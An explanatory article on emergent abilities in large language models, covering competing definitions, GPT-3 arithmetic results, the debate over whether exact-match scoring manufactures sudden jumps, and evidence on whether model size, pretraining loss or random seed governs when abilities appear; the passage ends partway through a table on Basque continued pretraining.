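# Emergent abilities of large language models: where they come from in training, and which tasks need them

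## What is an emergent ability of a language model?

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller or less trained models lack and larger or more trained models have. Three-digit addition became the standard example. In 2020, OpenAI described eight sizes of GPT-3. The smaller ones got nearly all such sums wrong and the largest got about four in five right, though nobody had set out to teach them arithmetic. In 2022, researchers, many of them at Google, grouped dozens of similar cases under the term "emergent abilities", which has been used widely and rather loosely since.

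### Training, scale and prompts

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one; in GPT-3 it averages about 0.7 of a word. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that no programmer writes in facts such as "apples grow on trees".

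Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Its yardstick is the pretraining loss, the average error of those predictions. For a single token the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so over N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all the tokens before it)

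A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the probability were always one in a thousand, the loss would be 6.9. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

"Scale" covers three quantities that usually grow together: the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each one an addition or multiplication. A common estimate is six FLOPs per parameter per training token. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

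A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, which researchers can use to test what the model could do at that point. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. A base model has had only pretraining, while chatbots have also had later training, such as training on examples of instructions and good answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that developers want.

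A base model can attempt a task without further training if the task is written into its input, the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes prompts by how many worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt usually has between ten and a hundred, as many as fit. Learning a task from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. The choice of prompt can greatly affect the score. The largest GPT-3 model solved 34% of three-digit additions zero-shot, 66% one-shot and 80% few-shot. A low score therefore shows only that a model failed with the prompts tested.

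### The definition of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. CSET observes that this definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, which the rest of the paper requires. Without them, the definition would also cover abilities that improve slowly from nothing. The fuller criterion uses a scaling curve, which plots performance on a task against scale. Performance must stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb well above chance, in a way that could not be predicted by extending the curve from the smaller models. Such a curve is often called a breakthrough. Chance is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero when the model has to produce a number.

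For the addition test, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.9%, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Two-digit addition improved at smaller sizes, with scores of 12%, 56% and 100% for the same three models, so the threshold depends on how hard the sums are. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the figures cannot show whether accuracy jumps at one point in that gap or rises steadily across it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, raise this objection against claims of sharpness in general.

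Such curves were striking because loss, by contrast, falls predictably as scale grows. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe how it follows a power law, so that the measured points lie almost exactly on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. These regularities, called *scaling laws*, let developers estimate a larger model's loss in advance, but generally not what the model will be able to do. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), people seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn from examples only after they had trained it.

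A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its performance on one task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which varies far more from day to day than the seasonal average does. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million of the training text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives this token a probability close to 1 where a smaller model gave it one in a thousand. The loss on that token drops from 6.9 to about zero, which lowers the average loss by only 0.000007, too little to see on a plot.

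Ganguli and colleagues described two other cases besides addition. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, barely above guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of attempts that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after changing very little over the previous hundredfold increase. This jump was much milder than Gopher's, and most attempts still failed.

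Wei and colleagues listed the smallest model at which each ability had shown up so far. Four of their entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, improved by writing out the steps first | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
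| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds mark where performance first rises above chance, which may be well short of competence. Addition is listed at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten answers wrong. On Word in Context, the last row, GPT-3 had done no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture and training objective were the cause. PaLM, a Google model, later beat chance through greater scale, without the changes they had proposed.

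These thresholds describe models of the early 2020s. Wei and colleagues did not regard them as fixed, and already had counterexamples. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, perhaps because its training text was better. The thresholds have since fallen much further. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gets 76.7% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, well above the score of Gopher, which is thirty-five times the size. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a base model of only 0.6 billion parameters that leads a rival by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, so it solves at least 21% of them. Small models of 2026 differ from those of 2020 in their training text as well as their size, so an ability does not require a fixed number of parameters.

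### Three senses of "emergent"

An emergent ability can mean one that appears suddenly with scale, though people also use the term in other ways. This is the most common meaning in academic work on language models, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The best-known list, Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, also uses this meaning. Fifty-one of its entries are single MMLU subjects, such as marketing, virology and high school geography, so the total depends partly on how finely the exam's makers divided it. Critics have also argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the sudden jumps in performance.

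Other writers call an ability emergent when it arises without anyone training the model for it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their leading example is in-context learning in GPT-3. Taken broadly, this definition covers nearly everything a neural network does, because programmers specify how the network learns but don't write its skills themselves.

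Rogers and Luccioni find two different claims in it. The first is that the developers did not know the training text contained lessons in the skill. This is easily true and not very interesting, since a model that produces plausible chess moves has presumably trained on some of the many chess games on the web. The second is that the text contained no such lessons. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence that any ability meets this description, and of no adequate way to check. Addition shows why checking is hard. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their 2,000 three-digit test problems and found 17, so the model had not simply stored the answers. The model also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was doing some sort of calculation. But they searched only for those exact problems, written in two ways, so we don't know how many other sums, price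 lists and arithmetic lessons the text contained.

A stricter usage comes from the study of complex systems. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word for abilities that rest on a new internal organisation of the network that allows a simpler description of how it works. They do not require the ability to appear suddenly. Berti and colleagues agree that an abrupt rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense, and add that most of the 137 listed abilities have not been tested against this definition. A benchmark score cannot show whether an ability meets it, because a model could get the same score on addition problems, for example, by using a compact procedure for adding or many narrow rules of thumb.

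The senses come apart in practice. Among the tests that Brown and colleagues devised was one with "cycled" letters, in which the model sees "lyinevitab" and has to answer "inevitably". Here are its few-shot scores beside those for addition, in per cent:

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
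| Cycled letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |

Nobody trained GPT-3 to restore cycled words, and such an artificial puzzle is unlikely to be common on the web, though Brown and colleagues could not rule it out. The largest model solved under 4% of them without examples, so it seems to have learned the task largely from the prompt. This ability is emergent in Bommasani and colleagues' sense, but it does not appear suddenly, because scores rise with almost every increase in model size. Wei's list does include a word-unscrambling task, but that task comes from another collection of tests and was given to other models. Whether the ability to unscramble words emerges suddenly seems to depend on which test is used.

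An ability can also be called emergent even though models were trained for it. Wei and colleagues count as emergent the benefit that models get from a "scratchpad", a space for intermediate results, when adding eight-digit numbers. This benefit depends on scale, appearing at 40 million parameters, but only after researchers have trained the models to write out the intermediate steps.

From here on, "emergent ability" means an ability that is absent in smaller or less trained models and present in larger or more trained ones. Other uses of the term are noted where they occur.

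### Across sizes and within one run

That sense allows two kinds of comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a chosen measurement, and treats it as a hypothesis to test, not an explanation. The sequence can be finished models of increasing size, as in the GPT-3 table, or checkpoints of a single model, where size is constant and only the amount of training changes. Ganguli and colleagues had already separated the two in a footnote that mentions "grokking", an abrupt gain while one network is trained on a small algorithmic task.

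An ability can appear abruptly as models get larger or as a single model trains, and the two are connected. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that models learned simple skills, such as copying a string or completing a pattern, abruptly during training, at moments that varied with the starting weights. Larger models learned them earlier and in more of the runs. A scaling curve often has only one finished run per point. Such a curve can't show whether a small model that scores at chance is too small for the task, needed a few thousand more training steps, or had an unlucky random seed.

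One question is whether the jumps in ability are real or come from the scoring and, if they are real, how the model's size, internal workings, training text or later training produces them. The other is which tasks require an emergent ability. GPT-3's few-shot score on trivia questions rose from 7% to 71% across the same eight sizes without a sudden jump, as one would expect if larger models simply store more facts. A good score on a task that looks hard may also come from memory, knowledge of common language patterns, or slight generalization from familiar text.

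## Does the scoring method make gradual progress look sudden?

Many of the tests behind the reported jumps give no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. They accepted that large models do things that small ones can't, but doubted that the change is sharp and unpredictable, as the fuller 2022 criterion requires.

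### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. If p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then p = e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now suppose that an answer is n tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

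accuracy ≈ pⁿ

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right, it gets all five tokens of an answer right 3% of the time when p = 0.5, 59% when p = 0.9 and 95% when p = 0.99. Between the first two values, p less than doubles, while accuracy grows nineteenfold.

The table below describes an imaginary family of models in which every tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token. Answers are again five tokens long.

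| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 65% |

The number of wrong tokens falls gradually as models get larger. Exact-match accuracy stays near zero for the first three sizes and then rises quickly, although the models don't improve abruptly at any point. The rise is sharper for longer answers. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer is 0.1% at p = 0.5 and 35% at p = 0.9.

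The design of a test can exaggerate the effect. A test with 2,000 problems is too small to detect a success rate far below one in 2,000, so the smallest model in the table would almost certainly score zero and appear to have no ability. Gaps between model sizes, like the one between the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, also make progress look more sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification, because errors within an answer are not independent. For instance, forgetting a carry makes the next digit wrong. They claim only that the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

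### Arithmetic again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that outsiders could query in early 2023, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, performance improved steadily with size.

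Another test kept exact match but used more problems. Even the smallest model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

Berti and colleagues dispute both results. They argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. The results of the larger test are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary axis, the jump would still appear. Edit distance can also improve for reasons that have little to do with adding, since a model that has learned to stop after four or five digits needs fewer corrections than one that produces longer answers.

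Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, made a more practical objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to care about exact match, but it doesn't address the claim that the underlying progress is gradual.

GPT-3's published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check of that claim. If every answer has three digits, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, that chance is the cube root of the score. It comes to 13% for the 125-million-parameter model, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. Digit accuracy rose by 8 points while size grew more than fiftyfold, then by 72 points over the next 26-fold increase. Correcting for exact match therefore makes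 the early part of the curve less flat, but a pronounced bend remains. The calculation is crude because about half of the sums have four digits, the smallest model's score rests on about four correct answers, and GPT-3's tokenizer often joins several digits into one token. Joining digits weakens the scoring argument, because errors compound less when an answer has fewer tokens.

### Jumps made to order

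Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the same effect in BIG-Bench, a collection of some 220 tasks. Of the BIG-Bench results that Wei had marked by hand as emergent, over 92% used one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, although the collection has 39 preferred rules. Both rules are very common for such tasks, so the 92% figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that combining the tasks with some 40 metrics and 10 model families gives tens of thousands of curves, and a few would look sudden by chance.

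They then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody, as far as they knew, had reported any. Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count stayed low and then rose sharply. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but appeared to leap when they were scored as correct only if they classified several images in a row correctly.

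The image experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they leave open whether scoring created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice question the model picks one option, so errors can't compound across a string of tokens. Wei and colleagues made this point in 2022, calling the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer's group answers that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the right option gradually rises above that of every other option, the score on that question flips from 0 to 1. But a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and if they flipped at different model scales, the average would rise gradually. The average would jump only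 if many questions flipped at about the same scale, and a threshold doesn't explain why they would.

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the threshold with a continuous measure, the Brier score. For each answer option, it takes the difference between the probability the model gives and the correct value, which is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then squares these differences and adds them up. Lower scores are better. When they applied it to BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in accuracy, the jumps disappeared.

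Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, got the opposite result. They tested checkpoints of three models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. On all three measures, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved.

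The Brier score did start to fall earlier, but Du's group explains why that is not progress on the exam. On a four-option test where each letter is right a quarter of the time, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses any knowledge of the subject, so only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's smooth curves. Assuming that the plotted scores are divided by the number of options, they calculate the score for guessing on each of the four tasks and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat it.

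This reply supports part of the original claim. The curves still show a flat stretch followed by a rise when the measure changes, and extending the flat stretch would not have predicted the rise. But the rise was gradual, and nothing in these curves suggests that the models acquired the knowledge for a 57-subject exam all at once.

Earlier evidence from Wei and colleagues supports the scoring argument only in part. They plotted the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed jumps. The loss improved even among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose accuracy was still close to chance, as expected if the scoring method hides gradual progress. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss began improving faster at about the size where accuracy took off. On the other three, which were multiple-choice, the average log-probabilities of right and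 wrong options moved together in the smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Wei later noted that the loss looked slightly smoother than accuracy on one of the written tasks, a form of arithmetic, but had a large kink on another, transliterating text with the International Phonetic Alphabet.

Scores on some of these tasks also jumped under BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that compare a written answer with a reference and give credit for partial overlap. That evidence is weaker because these metrics can create jumps too. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both metrics fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

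### Smooth in hindsight

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that finding a measure on which a sudden improvement looks smooth does not make the improvement predictable. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets near a metre. Anyone who knows to measure height can predict the success.

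For many real tasks, nobody knows what to measure. Reasoning tasks require a model to get a whole series of steps right, and researchers may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any model has solved it. Barak concludes that developers might forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot. Wei reported that his group had the same difficulty, because their loss curves had not let them use smaller models to predict the jumps in accuracy. In 2024, outside scientists complained to Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper gives no way to tell when, or on which metrics, abrupt improvement will appear.

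Forecasting has since improved. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that has a model attempt the same problem repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice. Dividing successes by attempts estimates the success rate, even one as low as 1 in 100,000, so researchers can track how such low rates rise from small models to larger ones. The method works only where random guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

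*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a newer result from DataDecide, a 2025 project that covered 25 pretraining corpora and 14 small model scales. Scores based on the probability of the correct answer made MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with only 0.01% of the target computation. The predictions were about which corpus would produce the better large model, which is easier to predict than the size at which an ability will appear.

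### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, the lead author of the 2023 paper, later found that smooth measures have limits. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), he, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a model's probabilities become a score. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct option among all the tokens the model could produce. It then discards everything except the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer.

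The rescaling hides much of the gradual progress. A small model might give each of four options a probability of 0.01 and spread the other 96% over tokens that are not answers. A larger model that has learned that an answer should be one of the four might give each a probability of 0.2. The probability of the correct option has risen twentyfold, but after rescaling it is 0.25 for both models, the same as guessing.

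To measure the loss of predictability, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how closely the models' scores on each question followed the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only 40% of questions reached that level. Converting the rescaled probabilities to Brier scores changed the correlations little, but converting them to right-or-wrong answers weakened the correlations further.

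Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probability that the model gives to the wrong options. If the right one of four options has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model answers incorrectly, though the right option still has 0.4. These shifts don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. There is some hope of doing this, because right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as computation grows, according to the 2024 paper. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

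This also corrects the 2023 advice to use continuous measures such as the Brier score for forecasting. A Brier score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but it is harder to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The log-probability of the right answer is easy to forecast because it leaves those out, but for the same reason it can't show whether the model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

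### The jumps that scoring leaves over

The weakest step in the scoring argument is the first, which assumes that p rises smoothly because the loss falls smoothly. The loss is an average that any single task barely affects, so p may not rise smoothly for the tokens of one task. The kink in the transliteration task is one sign of this. Berti and colleagues cite another, from experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models began to absorb the facts abruptly, both as they got larger and as the share of biographies increased. These transitions appeared in the loss on text held out from training, a continuous measure with no threshold.

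Models of the same size can also differ abruptly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small transformers on addition, changing only the random seed, and then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. Scored by exact match, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. To check whether the scoring had created the split, the researchers also measured each model's highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, and they still found the two groups. This loss is a natural continuous counterpart to exact match, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

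A smooth curve can also rise long before a model becomes useful. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed small transformers through training and recorded when the log-probability of the correct answer was halfway between its starting and final values. This happened 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached its own threshold, which confirms that exact scoring hides early progress. At the halfway point, however, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%, so the model had improved but still failed the task most of the time. An ability that small models lack and large models have is still emergent in the broad sense, even if it developed smoothly.

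The scoring method best explains sudden jumps on tasks with long answers where one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong, such as four-digit addition, and on tests too small to detect rare successes. It explains much less of the accuracy curve for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter and the probability of the correct choice stays at chance before it rises.

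## Do model size, training loss or chance decide when an ability appears?

If a jump in performance remains when the scoring method changes, something in training must determine when it happens. Early lists of emergent abilities gave a parameter count for each one, implying that a model acquires an ability once it is large enough. Some researchers have since proposed that an ability appears when the pretraining loss falls below a certain level. Others think it appears partly by chance, so that a model trained with one random seed acquires it while an otherwise identical model trained with a different seed does not.

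### Size is a poor guide on its own

The 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than GPT-3 and LaMDA on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including spotting anachronisms, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM used less training computation, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 5.5 × 10²³ for LaMDA. But it was trained on more text, 780 billion tokens against 300 billion for GPT-3 and 674 billion for LaMDA. Its text also contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its tokenizer split numbers into single digits. Nobody has retrained the models changing one factor at a time, which would be very expensive, so we don't know which of these differences mattered.

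DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla allow a cleaner comparison because they used almost the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. Both models scored above chance on MMLU, so Gopher's 280 billion parameters were not necessary for that. In 2023, the even smaller 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was trained with less computation.

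Size still matters when the training text stays the same. Wei's group found that answering the Persian questions required both PaLM's training text and 62 billion parameters. The smaller PaLM failed, and so did larger models trained on other text.

A better measure would reflect both a model's size and what it has learned from its text. Wei's group tried perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4. They plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The curves looked much like those for computation, because perplexity and computation moved together in these two families. Separating the two required training models that reached the same loss in different ways.

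### Models with the same loss score alike

A small model that reads a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model that reads less. Du and colleagues tested whether two such models also have the same abilities. They trained more than 30 models from scratch with one architecture, one tokenizer and one mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. Three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, read 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, read between 33 and 500 billion tokens. The twelve tests came in English and Chinese pairs:

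| Task | English test | Chinese test | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, answered from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improve from the start |
| Choosing what is likely to happen next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improve from the start |
| Questions about a given text | RACE | C3 | Improve from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improve from the start |
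| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until the loss is about 2.2 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until the loss is about 2.2 |

Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores better than computation did. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, the models' TriviaQA scores were indistinguishable. When they plotted the same scores against computation, each model size had a separate curve on most tasks.

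On eight tests, scores rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, where a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 11%. The shared threshold is surprising because the four include both MMLU, which is answered with a single letter, and GSM8K, which needs a written solution. RACE is multiple-choice like MMLU, but its scores improved from the beginning, so the format can't explain MMLU's late start. Du's group suspects that difficulty explains the difference. RACE supplies an article to answer from, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject already.

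They went on to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Their definition also accounts for thresholds in size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss L of a model with N parameters roughly follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. If an ability appears once the loss drops below η, the model needs at least

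N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Take η = 2.2, and suppose for illustration that N₀ is 100 million, α is 0.25 and L∞ is 1.7. The threshold is then 100 million × 0.5⁻⁴, or 1.6 billion parameters. If longer training lowers L∞ to 1.6, the threshold falls to about 770 million. The same ability would then appear in a model half the size, with no change in the loss it requires.

There is strong evidence that loss predicts performance in general, but weaker evidence for the threshold. All 28 of the smaller models stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. Only the three long runs reached a loss below 2.2, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent trials. Du and colleagues also examined the LLaMA and Pythia model families. Models of different sizes again mostly followed the same curve of performance against loss, although the largest LLaMA scored below smaller ones at the same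 loss early in its training. Neither family could test the threshold, because no Pythia model beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. Two models that predict the passage equally well, each with a total loss of 550, would have losses of 2.2 and 2.75 per token. Loss also depends on the text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Du's group acknowledges both limits and suggests comparing different models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

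Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied what Du's group had held fixed. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured loss per byte of text when comparing tokenizers, which removes the problem just described. For each benchmark, they recorded the model's loss on the correct answers. Models trained on the same text followed nearly the same curve, whatever their size, and the tokenizer made only a small difference. Mamba, which lacks a transformer's attention, behaved much like Llama. Changing the training text, however, shifted the whole curve.

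Two of their Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens, show how large the shift can be. One was trained on C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Their average losses on five sets of held-out text were almost equal, at 3.61 and 3.63, but on the correct answers to MMLU, the C4 model had a loss of 5.04 and the FineWeb-Edu model 2.14.

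These measurements support the claim that models with equal loss perform equally well, as long as they were trained on the same text. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because the loss on the correct answers doesn't take the wrong options into account. For example, one of the Mamba families followed a smooth curve on ARC Challenge without ever beating chance.

### Equal loss with unequal abilities

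Even two models trained on the same text can have the same loss but different scores. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. A standard optimizer adds up the changes computed from several batches of text and takes one step. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a temporary copy of the model, then uses the copy's total movement to update the real model. This favours weights where a change that helps with one kind of text also helps with others.

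The standard and Nexus models with 3 billion parameters reached nearly the same pretraining loss (1.606 and 1.602), but the standard model scored 44% on GSM8K and the Nexus model scored 59%. The Nexus model also did better on a harder set of maths problems, with 40% against 32%, but it scored only one point higher on MMLU and three points lower on a test of graduate-level science questions. When the two models had 1 billion parameters and identical losses, the Nexus model scored only two points higher on GSM8K.

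These results conflict with the simplest form of the loss explanation and with the finding by Mayilvahanan's group that ordinary optimizer settings hardly matter, though that group had allowed that an unusual training method might behave differently. The comparison shows that models with equal loss can differ in how well they perform a task. But because both of the larger models could already solve many GSM8K problems, it doesn't show that the ability first appeared at a different loss.

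The shape of a network can have a similar effect. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a model of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on benchmarks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found occasional similar mismatches between models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Lower loss still usually went with better performance.

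A larger gap appeared when researchers taught finished English-language models a new language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued pretraining Llama 2 and other models, training one version of each on Basque alone and another on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in Basque, where guessing scores about 26%.

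| Model and text | Perplexity on Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests | Accuracy on pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before Basque training | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, before Basque training | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
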